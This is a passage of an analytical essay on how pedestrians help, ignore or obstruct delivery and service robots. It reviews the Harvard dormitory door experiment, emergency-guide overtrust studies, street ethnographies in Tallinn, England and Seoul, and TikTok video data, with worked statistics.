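The designers' best reply is that people can judge for themselves if the robot shows them what the trouble is. The "HELP ME" on a robot's screen in Pittsburgh gave passers-by very little information. People who looked through the peephole learned much more, because they could see which patch of ground was causing the problem, and they usually examined it and the path beyond before answering. Someone who saw police tape through the same lenses would know enough to leave the robot where it was.

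So far, though, researchers have mostly studied explanations as a way to get more help. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), a robot guiding visitors round a building needed them to work the lift. Visitors helped more when the robot told them what it couldn't do, but not when it told them what it intended to do. The visitors were relying on the robot to show them the way, so they had a reason to help that bystanders lack.

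The role-playing sessions suggest how a robot's explanation could backfire. Four participants became more sympathetic when they learned that the robot had not malfunctioned and that something outside it, such as an obstacle people had put there, was to blame. "Then it's the human's fault", one of them said. But people also put up police tape, and a robot that says only that tape is blocking its way might persuade a bystander to help it past the tape. It would have to add that the tape may mean the street is closed.

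To explain its problem to a passer-by, the robot must have some idea of what it is looking at. If its software registers police tape only as an object, the robot can't report anything more specific. If it reliably recognises a police line, it doesn't need a passer-by, because it can turn round or alert its operator. An explanation is most useful between these cases, when the software detects a possible closure but can't confirm it. For example, a plastic barrier across half a footway could mark a live worksite or be left over from last week, and a person standing there can often tell which at a glance.

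What the robot asks for then matters. Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish between a helper who performs an action for the robot and one who gives it information. If the robot asks someone to move the barrier, the only sign of the closure may be gone before its operator has seen it. If it asks whether the footway is closed, the barrier stays up while the operator considers the answer. The robot can also act on a passer-by's answer that the footway is closed without knowing who gave it, because a mistake would only cause an unnecessary detour. Acting on a wrong answer that the footway is open would send the robot into a worksite.

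Even a careful question might make people less critical of the robot. *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that children trusted a robot more after it had asked them for help, much as some of the adults did on campus. People who take a request as a sign that the robot knows its limits may also assume that it wouldn't ask for anything improper. An experiment could test this by having the same robot stop at a puddle and at a closed footway, with and without an explanation, and counting how many people help it continue each time. If the designers are right, the explanation should reduce help at the closed footway and leave it unchanged at the puddle.

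## The view that help is overtrust: the Harvard dormitory experiment

In March 2016 Serena Booth, then a student at Harvard, tested how people respond to a request they should refuse. She placed a robot at the locked doors of student dormitories in the evening and had it ask whoever came along to let it in. Booth and colleagues published the results in 2017 and concluded that people's willingness to help such a robot can seriously threaten a building's security.

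### A robot at a locked door

The robot was a Turtlebot, a knee-high research machine on wheels. A hidden operator drove it, watched through its camera and chose its replies from a short script. The two dormitories each housed 350 to 500 people and had doors that opened with a card. Signs at every entrance discouraged piggybacking, which means following someone with access into a secure area with their consent. Less than a week before the study, students received an email warning about thieves who got in this way.

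As someone approached, the robot said "Hello! Would you let me in?" and added "Please" if the person kept walking. The door closed too fast for the robot to follow anyone in, so it could enter only if someone held the door or pressed the button that opens it for wheelchair users.

In some trials the robot stood inside and asked to go out. The researchers expected people to agree more readily to this, because a robot leaving the building poses less of a security risk. In other trials it posed as a delivery robot and asked to come in. It said it was making a delivery, and it carried cookies from a shop the students knew in a clear box with the logo of Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented.

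The 108 participants learned about the study only after they had met the robot, so they were bystanders in the ordinary sense. Of these, 47 came alone and 61 came in 25 groups, which made 72 trials. They helped the robot this often:

| Robot and request | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
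| Delivery robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

### How much the numbers can show

The largest difference is between the plain robot and the delivery robot when people met them alone. The odds of entry are the number of times the robot got in divided by the number of times it did not. Dividing the delivery robot's odds by the plain robot's gives

odds ratio = (16/5) ÷ (3/13) ≈ 13.9

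To find the uncertainty, the usual method takes the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is about 2.63. Its standard error depends on the four counts:

√(1/16 + 1/5 + 1/3 + 1/13) ≈ 0.82

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 2.63, which is about 2.8 to 69 when converted back from logarithms. The disguise very probably made people more willing to open the door, but the increase in the odds could be anything from a near tripling to a much larger effect. The undergraduate thesis behind Booth and colleagues' work gives p = 0.0008 for the same comparison, so a gap this wide would be very unlikely if the disguise made no difference. The published paper reports a smaller odds ratio, 6.73, because its model also includes the groups, who let the robot in at similar rates whether or not it was disguised.

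The same calculation for the plain robot's two requests gives less support to Booth and colleagues' claim that individuals were as likely to help the robot in as out. Equal willingness would mean that the signs and the locked door had made no difference to them. The odds of helping the robot out were 2.9 times higher, with an interval from about 0.5 to 17, so the study was too small to show whether people were equally willing or much more careful about letting it in.

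Groups let the plain robot in far more often than individuals did, partly because the robot needed only one willing person. Most of the groups were pairs. If each member had independently had the same 3-in-16 chance of helping as someone alone, a pair would have let it in about 34% of the time:

1 − (13/16)² ≈ 34%

Groups let the robot in 71% of the time, so another factor was probably involved. Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by company and kept their doubts to themselves. But the researchers could not assign people to groups, and friends coming home together late in the evening may have been in a more playful mood. Many laughed and talked about how novel the robot was.

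### Why it matters that the robot looked legitimate

Many of the people the plain robot asked to let it in called the situation weird and said they could not tell what the robot was for. Nobody gave that reason for helping or refusing the delivery robot, and almost everyone interviewed thought it was delivering cookies. The logo, the food and the spoken explanation always appeared together, so the study cannot show which of them persuaded people.

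A commercial delivery robot has a company's logo and a plausible errand. If the Harvard result holds elsewhere, people will let it through doors they would keep closed to an unfamiliar machine, and they would do the same for any robot disguised as one. Booth's disguise required little more than a plastic box and some cookies.

The people who helped the robot had fairly good reason to believe its disguise, since most robots that carry food under a company's name are probably there to deliver it. But they had almost no evidence that it was allowed inside. Having an order to deliver doesn't give a robot permission to enter a building. The customer might have been expecting to collect the order outside, and the other residents hadn't agreed to let the robot in.

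Only one of the 108 participants stopped to ask the robot whether it had card access, according to *In automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school. "Do you have swipe?" the student asked. The operator had no scripted answer and repeated the request, and the student's group let the robot in. Booth found it troubling that nobody else had asked.

Some people were careful in other ways. One student heard the robot speak, shouted for the security guard and ran to him. The guard knew about the study and let them both in, but the researchers counted the student as having refused. Another backed away and used a different door about 20 metres off. Most people who met the plain robot alone didn't let it in, and they didn't need to question it first.

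### What people believed when they opened the door

Booth and colleagues define overtrust as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. But they count every successful entry as overtrust, which assumes that nobody would open the door without that belief.

The paper's definition of overtrust doesn't fit well with the participants who thought of a bomb, because someone who suspects a bomb and opens the door anyway has not overlooked the risk. The robot got help in 13 of the 15 trials in which someone named a bomb as a possibility, and in 29 of the 57 in which nobody did. Booth and colleagues suggest that the participants who suspected a bomb may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger. Bystanders at an emergency sometimes do this, and the cameraman and the operator may have done so in Hollywood.

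It is also unclear when the people who mentioned a bomb first thought of it, because the researchers counted remarks made at the door together with answers from the interview afterwards. According to the paper, the interviewer asked people who had helped what concerns they had, and asked those who refused why they had done so. A question about concerns makes it easier to mention a bomb, which could have raised the count among helpers. The difference in helping was also not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078). The study therefore does not establish that fear of a bomb makes people more helpful, although it shows that some people who mentioned one had still opened the door.

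Other helpers' motives had little to do with trust. One woman admitted she had let the delivery robot in only to share the video on Snapchat.

The participants' ratings of their own trust are hard to interpret. People who rated their trust in autonomous systems higher were more likely to have helped the robot (a correlation of 0.38), but they gave the ratings after meeting it, and helping may have changed their opinion. Similarly, in a study by Flanagan and colleagues, a robot's request for help raised children's trust. Lone participants gave almost the same average rating whether they had met the plain robot (3.10 out of 5) or the delivery robot (3.06), though they let the delivery robot in four times as often. The disguise seems to have changed what they thought this robot was doing without making them trust robots more in general.

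### The emergency robot behind the idea

Booth's interest in apparent legitimacy came partly from an experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016. A robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, sometimes by an obviously roundabout route. Then smoke filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot directed them towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 followed it, including those it had taken by the roundabout route. Several said afterwards that the robot had seemed legitimate because of its lit sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT".

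GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that publicised the study, took it as a sign that people may trust robots too much for their own safety in emergencies. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, still held this view in a 2024 talk (*Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*).

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, give another explanation. They point out that the researchers had asked participants whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have suggested the answer. Weerawardhana's team instead described or showed people a robot giving instructions and asked why they would comply. In one online study of 50 people, 94% said they would follow a robot out of a burning building, typically because they wouldn't know where else to go. The team argues that following someone shows trust only if the follower feels both at risk and free to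 choose, and that people in a fire may see no other choice.

Only 26% of the same people said they would have handed the robot their ID. The figure rose to 38% when the researchers told them that a security guard had deployed it. This supports the idea that apparent authority matters, though the effect was much smaller than that of the cookies at Harvard, and people were only predicting what they would do. Some participants became more suspicious, because the robot's claim about who had sent it could be false.

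Only about a third of the evacuees had seen the doorway they came in by, according to a later summary by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*. The others could hardly have been choosing the robot over an exit they had not seen. In further trials, people refused to follow the robot if it had never worked, or if it pointed into a dark room with a couch in the way.

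The evacuation researchers later used virtual reality, partly because staging emergencies is difficult and expensive. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the data are doubtful if people don't find the emergency convincing. In one simulation in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), a robot went towards one exit while a crowd ran towards another, and most people followed the crowd, so the influence of other people can outweigh trust in a robot.

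The dormitory is a better place to study trust in one respect, because anyone there could walk past the robot. But the students may not have felt at risk.

### Tests in other buildings

In the closest replication, described in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) placed Pepper, a humanoid robot, by the secured entrance to offices above a public library in Ghent, Belgium. Staff had strict instructions not to let anyone in. Of 20 people, eight let the robot through, eight ignored it, and four challenged it and refused. When the researchers repeated the test at lunchtime with the robot carrying a pizza, staff let it in every time, in about a dozen encounters.

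This repeats the Harvard pattern among working adults, and larger groups were again more likely to help. People helped in all 12 encounters, but that is still compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. The pizza gave the robot a purpose and also filled its hands, so people could see why it needed someone to hold the door. Because the researchers tested the plain robot first, some of the difference may come from the time of day or from staff having grown used to the robot.

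Washburn and colleagues had less success getting people through doors in a 2022 study at the University of Nevada, Reno. They recruited students in a library to follow a robot and deliver its packages. One stop was outside a common room that looked as though it might be private. Nine of eleven people on their own left an unlabelled package on the floor outside, but five of seven went in when the package had a label. All the groups went in, with or without a label. People apparently took the label, a modest sign of legitimacy, to mean that the package belonged inside.

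Nobody opened the door for the robot at an emergency exit, even when it waited there for a minute. Washburn and colleagues conclude that people did not overtrust it. But the robot only beeped, and several participants were unsure what it wanted. In a separate test, people understood a request to open a door only when the robot made it in words. So the result is weak evidence that participants would have refused a clear request, though one student did have a sensible reason for leaving the package on the ground, which was that an Amazon driver wouldn't open someone's door.

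A robot can get people to do things without looking authoritative. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic service table to 44 students who thought they had finished an experiment, with a tablet inviting them to answer 300 more questions. Of the 22 students who met a 95 cm table, 17 picked up the tablet, as did 15 of the 22 who met a 132 cm table. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the students who met the shorter table answered significantly more questions. Most sidewalk delivery robots are low, so their height may not be a disadvantage when they ask for something.

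Research on what makes people comply with robots is inconsistent. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews several experiments in which making a robot more human-like had no significant effect on compliance, and one in which its credibility made no difference. In one study, people complied more with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, while in another they complied more with a robot that had no authority. The effect of a delivery disguise at a door looks fairly robust so far, but other ways of making a robot seem more official may not make people more obedient.

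### Courtesy as the rival explanation

People also hold doors for human strangers. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 test in which undercover agents tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts (95%), a higher success rate than any version of the Harvard robot achieved. The researchers sent no human stranger to the dormitory doors, so their study can't show whether students trusted the robot more or less than they would have trusted a person.

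The airport figure is not a fair substitute for that missing comparison. A person can catch a closing door, but the robot needed someone to hold it, and the airports had employees constantly passing through. The success rate was also lower in a broader set of tests that included other routes, such as vehicle gates. Stefani (2000), in *Aviation Security*, told Congress that US transport department investigators had got into secure areas at eight airports in 117 of 173 attempts, or 68%. Even so, the tests make it likely that a good share of the students would have let in a polite human stranger.

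The delivery disguise works for people too. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) describes a typical way into a restricted building, in which an intruder poses as a delivery worker and asks someone to hold the door. Official-looking credentials can be even more effective. According to a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, investigators posing as plain-clothes police got into all 19 secure federal buildings and both airports that they tried, a result that overtrust of machines cannot explain.

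Some laboratory evidence suggests that people extend manners to robots. In *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor*, an experiment with 72 people, participants were more likely to buy raffle tickets at a robot's request if it had first done them a favour. The Harvard robot had done nobody a favour, so reciprocity can't explain what happened there. But Booth and colleagues suggest that students may have thought it rude to shut the robot out, and that such politeness could lead people to help even when they know the risk.

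People may also give in to a robot without trusting it. In an earlier obedience experiment, a small humanoid urged participants to keep renaming computer files, and 46% continued for 80 minutes even after saying they wanted to stop (IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*). *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) compares a robot with a person, which the Harvard study did not do, though it tests a supervisor's orders instead of a request at a door. People obeyed the humanoid robot considerably, but generally less than they obeyed a human, according to the release *When robot becomes boss* (2025). If the same holds at doors, people are not especially gullible about robots and let them in because they are used to letting others in.

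An unauthorised robot in the lobby is a problem for a building's residents whether people let it in out of trust or courtesy, but the reason matters when deciding what to do about it. Teaching people that robots can deceive would help if they wrongly believe that robots are harmless, but it may do little for someone who already suspects the robot is carrying a bomb and holds the door anyway. That person needs an easy way to refuse, such as leaving the robot outside, where the customer can collect the order.

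Airport tests offer some evidence that people can change their habits at doors. In tests by the Federal Aviation Administration, agents got into secure areas 56% of the time in spring 1999 but 32% in February 2000. The agency did not test exactly the same airports each time, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Stefani nonetheless credits continued testing and oversight with improving compliance. At one airport where employees kept letting testers in, the agency demanded immediate action, and guards at the doors then brought access under control.

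## The view that help is unpaid work on which the service depends

Most of what people do for delivery robots is too slight to remember, such as slowing down, stepping off the kerb or pulling a trolley aside. Ethnographers who followed the robots along ordinary streets to record these adjustments argue that the rescues people post online are only the visible part of a continual effort that the robots need to get through.

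Scholars of labour ask who gains from this help. Cheon and Shin borrow the writer Astra Taylor's word "fauxtomation" for systems that look automatic because the people who keep them running are out of sight. The operators and shop staff behind delivery robots are paid, but the pedestrians who help the robots are not.

### How people grant a robot passage

Pelikan and colleagues spent three days between August 2022 and March 2023 filming Starship robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, and recorded about 12 hours of video. They ordered deliveries and followed the robots that brought them, or followed any robot they came across. Then they went through short clips repeatedly to see who adjusted to whom, and in what order. This method produces detailed descriptions of single encounters, but it can't show how common each kind of encounter is.

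They say that robots are "granted passage", meaning that a robot gets down a street partly because people make way for it, usually without comment and often while hardly looking at it. The software and the control room account for only part of a successful delivery.

This footage shows the passer-by who interrupted a walk to press a crossing button for a robot. The clip lasts more than three minutes, so the robot may have waited for some time. Pelikan and colleagues discuss the episode only briefly, because other researchers and the press already notice this kind of help.

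In another exchange, a window cleaner saw a robot coming, stopped work and made room for it. A pedestrian would probably have hurried through the gap, but the robot seemed to slow down, perhaps because the gap was narrow. The cleaner said "come on, then", possibly for the benefit of the researcher with the camera, then "hurry up", and gave the robot a little kick. Pelikan and colleagues had seen the cleaner give up time and space for the robot before kicking it. Anyone who saw only the kick would have recorded it as an attack.

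Pelikan and colleagues stress that accommodating a robot does not mean accepting it. People may make way for a robot they would rather not have on their street, so a company can't treat a lack of trouble as consent. They cite the protests against robotaxis in San Francisco as an extreme example of what can happen when companies forget the people who do the accommodating.

### Stuck in the snow in Tallinn

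Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) studied the more visible kind of help in *With a Little Help of Humans*. Dobrosovestnova gives a fuller account in her doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025). She watched Starship robots in Tallinn on four days in December 2021, for one to two hours a day, and collected 194 social media posts about the robots from that autumn and winter. She also ordered three deliveries, followed each robot to her door and wrote down her own feelings on the way. She caught herself telling hesitant robots "C'mon, you can do it".

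Dobrosovestnova saw five people or groups help a robot, all of them passers-by. Three of the robots were stuck in snow, and people cleared it with a foot or gave the robot a gentle push. Someone else moved an electric scooter out of a robot's path, and another person pressed a crossing button. Heavy snow lay on Tallinn's streets on two of the four days, so her observations might have been quite different in a milder month. She also acknowledges that she had little training in fieldwork and no fixed protocol, and that she dropped the idea of counting people's reactions because one observer would miss too many.

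In the posts, people disagreed about whether to help at all. One writer was angry with somebody who had filmed a struggling robot without helping it. Another argued against helping, because developers need to find out where their product fails. Others objected to the company benefiting from the help. One told people not to give it "free labor" and to let stuck robots rust, and another wondered whether a request for help came from the robot or from "a low-wage worker asking remotely".

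A video of a police officer helping a robot across a street was among the things that first drew Dobrosovestnova to the subject. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* quotes the police account of what appears to be the same incident. A patrol noticed a robot stuck in the snow, unable to move forwards or backwards. No driver had stopped to let it cross, and no pedestrian had helped it. The officers pulled up at the crosswalk and one got out to help, but just then the robot freed itself. The police then stopped traffic so it could cross.

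These officers had the authority that the cameraman in Hollywood lacked. Drivers have to stop for a police officer, so the officers briefly changed the rules on that road. A passer-by raising a hand in the road might have looked much the same through the robot's camera, but drivers could have ignored them. The officers could direct the traffic but had no authority over the robot's instructions, so its software or an operator still had to judge that it could cross. The robot was at an ordinary crosswalk, and as far as the police account shows, the officers made a permitted crossing easier and did not take the robot past a boundary.

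The police ended their post by asking people to be humane towards robots. On the labour view, it is just as notable that public employees held up traffic for a private company's delivery robot.

### How much the free labour is worth

Dobrosovestnova thinks the objection is plausible. Some scholars define work as a source of economic value that people can sell or exchange, so an activity can be work without a contract or a wage. By that definition, a person who frees a robot is working, because they help complete a delivery that makes money for the company, though she adds that the contribution may be marginal.

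A rough calculation shows why people can disagree about its size. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 150,000 road crossings that Starship reports each day needs a passer-by to press a button, and that this takes 20 seconds. The passers-by together give

1,500 × 20 seconds ≈ 8.3 hours a day

That is about one employee's shift, spread over the company's whole fleet. But if nobody pressed the button and the company had to send someone, at 20 minutes a visit, it would need

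1,500 × 20 minutes = 500 hours a day

The figures for how often people help and how long it takes are invented, and a company would probably find a cheaper solution than sending staff, such as changing the route. Still, the gap between the two totals explains much of the disagreement. Each helper gives up almost nothing, but the company may save a lot because the helper is already there.

Calling help "work" leaves out some of the reasons people give it. Dobrosovestnova suggests that some helpers are caring for the robot, or for the people behind it, though she doesn't think "work" or "care" is a complete description. She is more worried about companies that deliberately encourage this care. Games and other playful requests, like those Yu's team tested in virtual reality, can make helping fun while hiding that the company is steering people into it.

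Starship can depend on bystanders' help in a snowy week even if it hopes to need less in future. Dobrosovestnova interviewed three of the company's developers in August 2022, on condition that they could check her text for sensitive information, and she reports that they aimed to reduce the robots' dependence on people. This fits the commenter's point that every rescue can hide a fault the engineers should fix. But the diplomat Illimar Lepik von Wirén wrote, in a post quoted by Estonian World, that a robot stuck in the snow in Tallinn saw him coming and asked for help in a synthesised voice.

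### Making way in Seoul

The Tallinn study concerns robots that had stopped. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) describe a way to study moving robots by walking alongside them for their whole working day. They spent a week in each of two districts of Seoul, a central business area that about 650,000 people pass through daily and a newer, slower district of homes and offices on the outskirts. The robots had been running for more than a year, so most people had got used to them.

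Their paper on robot labour appears to draw on the same two weeks of fieldwork as the first paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The labour paper reports more than 120 hours of fieldwork, interviews at 15 businesses and over 30 short conversations with people who shared the street with the robots, such as couriers and sanitation workers.

In both districts people consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved aside first. When someone stood in its path, a robot sounded a horn or said "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." The robots did this only for people. One honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor who was absorbed in a phone, but it drove silently round a barking dog. The robots went quietly round boxes, banners and one another. Cheon and Shin call the tacit expectation that people will yield to robots "robot privilege". The space around the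 dog and the leaflet distributor may have differed, but the pattern suggests that the robots could have steered round more people than they did.

People who worked on the street adapted most. A cargo driver had learned that two robots came by together at lunchtime, and he moved his cart aside for them. Others cleared the path before a robot arrived. A shopkeeper said that when a parked bicycle blocked the way, the robot "just waits until someone moves it".

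The robots gave shop staff more work than human couriers had. Staff carried orders outside, loaded the robot and sometimes split a large order between several machines, while an app beeped if they were slow to open the lid. They aren't strictly bystanders, because their employers had signed up for the service. Many of the owners valued the publicity, but a worker alone at the counter may have had less say in the arrangement.

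The people who did this extra work on the street were not especially resentful. They often described the robots as *giteukhada*, a Korean word for admirable that older people use for a child who has run an errand well. Passers-by were more likely to call the robots cute, and delivery riders thought they were too slow to be competition. People can like a robot and still do unpaid work for it, so these attitudes don't disprove the claim that companies depend on such work, but they are evidence against seeing everyone who makes way for a robot as a victim.

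### People who move for nothing

Similar problems arise indoors. *Walking with Robots*, which Pelikan wrote with two colleagues, analyses six hours of video of two large cleaning robots at a major European airport. In one clip, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through. It stops and wiggles from side to side, so the second person makes the gap wider. The robot then turns away without using the gap and goes round the far end of the queue, where a third person has to get out of its way.

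People on foot usually avoid getting in each other's way because each adjusts to the other. If one veers left, the other takes that as a cue to leave more room. The airport robots avoided nearly all collisions but took no part in this mutual adjustment. One drove between travellers and their luggage outside the toilets. Another got caught in a crowd leaving a plane at a gate, and a supervisor had to drive it out.

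The researchers chose their clips to show such trouble, and they acknowledge that the delays were short and the cleaning staff found the robots useful. They argue that the robots could be "good enough" only because people in public places are so practised at coping with disruption, and because cleaners supervised the machines and recleaned some of the floor themselves. They also expect the small frustrations to add up as robots become more common, which matters for delivery companies that plan to put many more of them on the same pavements.

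### What a good record measures

If people routinely make room, a robot's good safety record describes the public as well as the robot. Consider only the encounters in which a robot and a pedestrian are on course to meet. Let a be the share in which the pedestrian gets out of the way in time, and r the chance of a collision when the pedestrian doesn't. Then

collisions per encounter = (1 − a) × r

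A robot's collision rate is the share of people who don't get out of its way multiplied by the share of those people it hits. A company that counts only collisions can't tell what either number is. In an invented example, one robot works where 99.9% of people get out of the way, and it hits 1 in 100 of those who don't. Another works where 90% get out of the way, and it hits 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Both have the same record of one collision in 100,000 encounters. If both move to a street where 80% of people get out of the way, the first robot will have one collision in 500 encounters and the second will have one in 50,000.

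The share of people who make way seems to vary. In central Seoul, pedestrians walked fast, many of them looking at their phones, and often noticed a knee-high robot only at the last moment. Cheon and Shin saw near-collisions there and more relaxed encounters in the outer district. They point out in their labour paper that a robot can pass smoothly only if people are alert enough to notice it and quick enough to move. Someone who uses a walking frame or cannot see the robot may be unable to get out of its way in time.

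People also influence when the robots run. Some Seoul shop owners stopped accepting robot orders at their busiest times, and the airport's cleaners preferred to send their machines out at night, when the gates were quieter. These choices are sensible, but they leave less evidence about the most difficult hours.

A count of collisions also misses harm that a robot causes without touching anyone. In England, Pelikan and colleagues filmed a robot braking at markings on the ground, though nothing was in its way. It braked so hard that its back wheels left the pavement, and a pedestrian walking behind it stopped just in time, with one arm out for balance. The researchers saw many similar moments and experienced some themselves.

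Cheon and Shin propose that regulators make companies publish how often people intervene in the robots' operation. This would reveal much of the operators' hidden work, but company logs don't show when a pedestrian steps aside. To measure how much the robots' performance depends on pedestrians, someone has to watch the street, as Cheon and Shin did, and also count how often pedestrians help.

### Prams and carts

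Pedestrians also make way for prams and couriers' carts, and hardly anyone calls that unpaid work. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes how robots in Stockholm compete for space with pedestrians, cyclists, prams and outdoor cafés. Starship, a partner in the project, has begun running robots there without staff walking beside them. The researchers accept that some congestion is part of city life.

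A courier with a cart also earns money for someone, so the company's profit doesn't set the robot apart. A better reason is that the courier can return the favour. Someone pushing a cart or a pram can wait at a narrow point or pull over for a person on crutches, but the Seoul robots rarely did anything comparable. This is a difference of degree, because the robot that met the restaurant worker with the cones in England did stop and steer round his trolley.

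The courier also depends less on other people. If nobody helps, a courier can press the crossing button, move the parked bicycle or drag the cart out of the snow, and the delivery will probably still arrive, though late. A robot may stay stuck until someone comes. The free-labour objection is therefore stronger for button presses and rescues than for stepping aside, which people do for almost everything that moves along a pavement.

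A study could test the comparison by filming robots, prams and couriers with carts on the same stretch of pavement. It would record who changes course first, and how often each would have got stuck without help. If the robots gave way about as often as the people pushing prams, there would be little reason to treat stepping aside for a robot as a special burden. The Stockholm researchers are well placed to do this, because they plan two years of fieldwork, much of it on video, in a district with narrow pavements and plenty of prams.

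## How often people help, ignore or obstruct robots

Studies differ widely on how often people help robots. In a set of TikTok videos, passers-by helped in 13 of the 14 cases where a robot could not continue. At the campus puddle, 29 people or groups helped while about 13,000 people walked past, a rate of about 0.2%. The first figure is a share of stoppages and the second is a share of passers-by, so both can be right, since a stuck robot needs only one passer-by to help. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because at the campus rate roughly 1,200 people would have to pass before the chance of help reached 13 in 14, and few robots wait that long. Part of the gap probably comes from the task, since a wheel in a hole is easier to understand than a robot standing at a puddle. The way researchers found the videos probably explains much of the rest.

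### What people film and post

Yu and colleagues searched TikTok in November 2022 for delivery robots together with the word "lost" or "why". They found 612 videos and kept 117 after removing duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes, heavily edited clips and some others. A search for lost robots will mostly turn up robots in trouble, so the 14 stoppages are evidence of what people do after a robot stops, but not of how often robots stop.

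Seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot, and six pressed a crossing button or moved an obstacle. Another 11 people tried to direct a robot by voice or gesture when it was not moving or had entered a restricted area. One of them curled their fingers and said "come on" to a robot that did not move at a green light. Such a gesture can work only if the software recognises it or an operator is watching. Yu and colleagues counted the attempts but did not say how many succeeded.

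Of the 13 people who pushed, pressed or cleared, nine were also holding the camera and two others knew someone was filming them. The researchers recorded no sign that the remaining two were filming or knew of a camera.

Someone who films a robot has already noticed it and stopped to watch, which most passers-by don't do. Without the nine who were filming, the share of stoppages that ended in help could have been anywhere from 4 in 14 (29%), if nobody else had stepped in, to 13 in 14 (93%), if other people had stepped in every time.

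People also choose which videos to post. Let k be the number of times more likely a stoppage is to appear on TikTok if somebody helps than if nobody does. Then

true odds of help = odds in the videos ÷ k

In the videos, the odds that people help a stopped robot are 13 to 1. If a rescue is five times as likely to appear in a video as a stoppage where nobody helps, the true odds are 2.6 to 1, so people help in 72% of stoppages. If it is 20 times as likely, they help in 39%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and some people who post videos may be less likely to show rescues than stoppages without help. In Los Angeles, according to 404 Media, activists have been filming robots in compromising positions or after passers-by have knocked them over. A researcher who relied on their videos would probably find very little help.

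Yu and colleagues saw less bullying than earlier field studies had, though they acknowledge that people who mistreat robots may be less likely to post videos of it. Six people deliberately stepped in front of a robot to test it, one of them while pretending to tie a shoelace. Five playfully chased a robot, two pretended to kick one, and another put a drinks can on a passing robot. Nobody in the videos interfered with a robot that was struggling.

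The comments under the videos were even friendlier than the behaviour in them. Of 207 comments about people and robots working together, 204 supported helping or expressed sympathy for the robot. Only 15 of the commenters said they would help the robot themselves, and in 35 comments elsewhere in the data, people threatened reckless acts such as ramming a robot with a car. Neither kind of comment reliably predicts what the commenter would do on the street.

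### Helpers and passers-by in Pittsburgh

Researchers on the street can also see the people who walk past. During the Kiwibot trial in 2021, Weinberg and colleagues observed 25 hours of robot operation over 16 visits. They watched from places along the route, such as a café table, and did not follow the robots, so that people wouldn't associate them with the machines. They therefore saw only part of each robot's trip.

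They describe three people who clearly helped. The first two were the woman who lifted a robot's front wheel out of the edge of the sidewalk and the construction worker who raised the vacuum tube. The third was talking on her phone when a robot fell into a grate, sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME" on its screen. She walked over, leaned down to read the message and moved the robot out with her foot. The screen changed to "THANK YOU", and she told the person on the phone to hold on while she took a picture.

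The woman at the edge of the sidewalk studied her robot for about a minute before touching it, while the woman at the grate acted once she had read the screen. The message probably saved her some time, but the two robots were stuck in different places and the second was also making a loud noise, so these two cases aren't enough to tell how much difference the message made. The woman at the grate was still cautious, using only the toe of her boot and jumping back afterwards. Weinberg and colleagues suspect that people could take a siren as a warning to stay away, and they thought the written request was clearer.

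Others understood the problem and left the robot alone. A man posed his dog in front of a stuck robot for a photograph but didn't touch the robot. A woman watched from inside a shop as a robot repeatedly failed to get past the vacuum tube. She told the researcher that she thought it was stuck and that somebody was probably missing a delivery, but she didn't lift the tube. The construction worker later lifted it before the robot had to turn round again.

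Weinberg and colleagues say that many people passed robots without helping, but they don't give a number. Kiwibot staff working nearby also went to some of the stuck robots, so it is unclear whether a passer-by would have helped if the staff had taken longer. The trial shows that help wasn't rare, though it was too unreliable to plan around, and it doesn't provide a rate.

Streetsblog California (2022) reported similar anecdotes from some of Kiwibot's other pilot cities, where people righted robots that had tripped on broken pavement.

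### Kicks, graffiti and a café customer

The Pittsburgh trial's log of 17 incidents is the most detailed list of hostile acts in these studies. It includes the seven kicks, the three robots that people flipped or threw into a dumpster, and three cases of vandalism, such as graffiti and a traffic cone placed on a robot. One robot collided with a vehicle and another with a seated café customer. Weinberg and colleagues don't say what the other two incidents were.

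People attacked or vandalised a robot in 13 of the 15 incidents itemised in the log, and the researchers describe three rescues. The log covers the whole six months and draws on residents' calls and the operators' reports, while the rescues come from 25 hours of observation, so these counts don't show whether people in Pittsburgh treated the robots badly more often than they helped them.

A rough calculation puts the two on the same footing. The robots made 1,409 deliveries, all but nine of them simulated by the company. If each took half an hour, which is a guess, the robots spent about 705 hours on them. At the rate the researchers observed, people would have helped

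3 × 705 ÷ 25 ≈ 85 times

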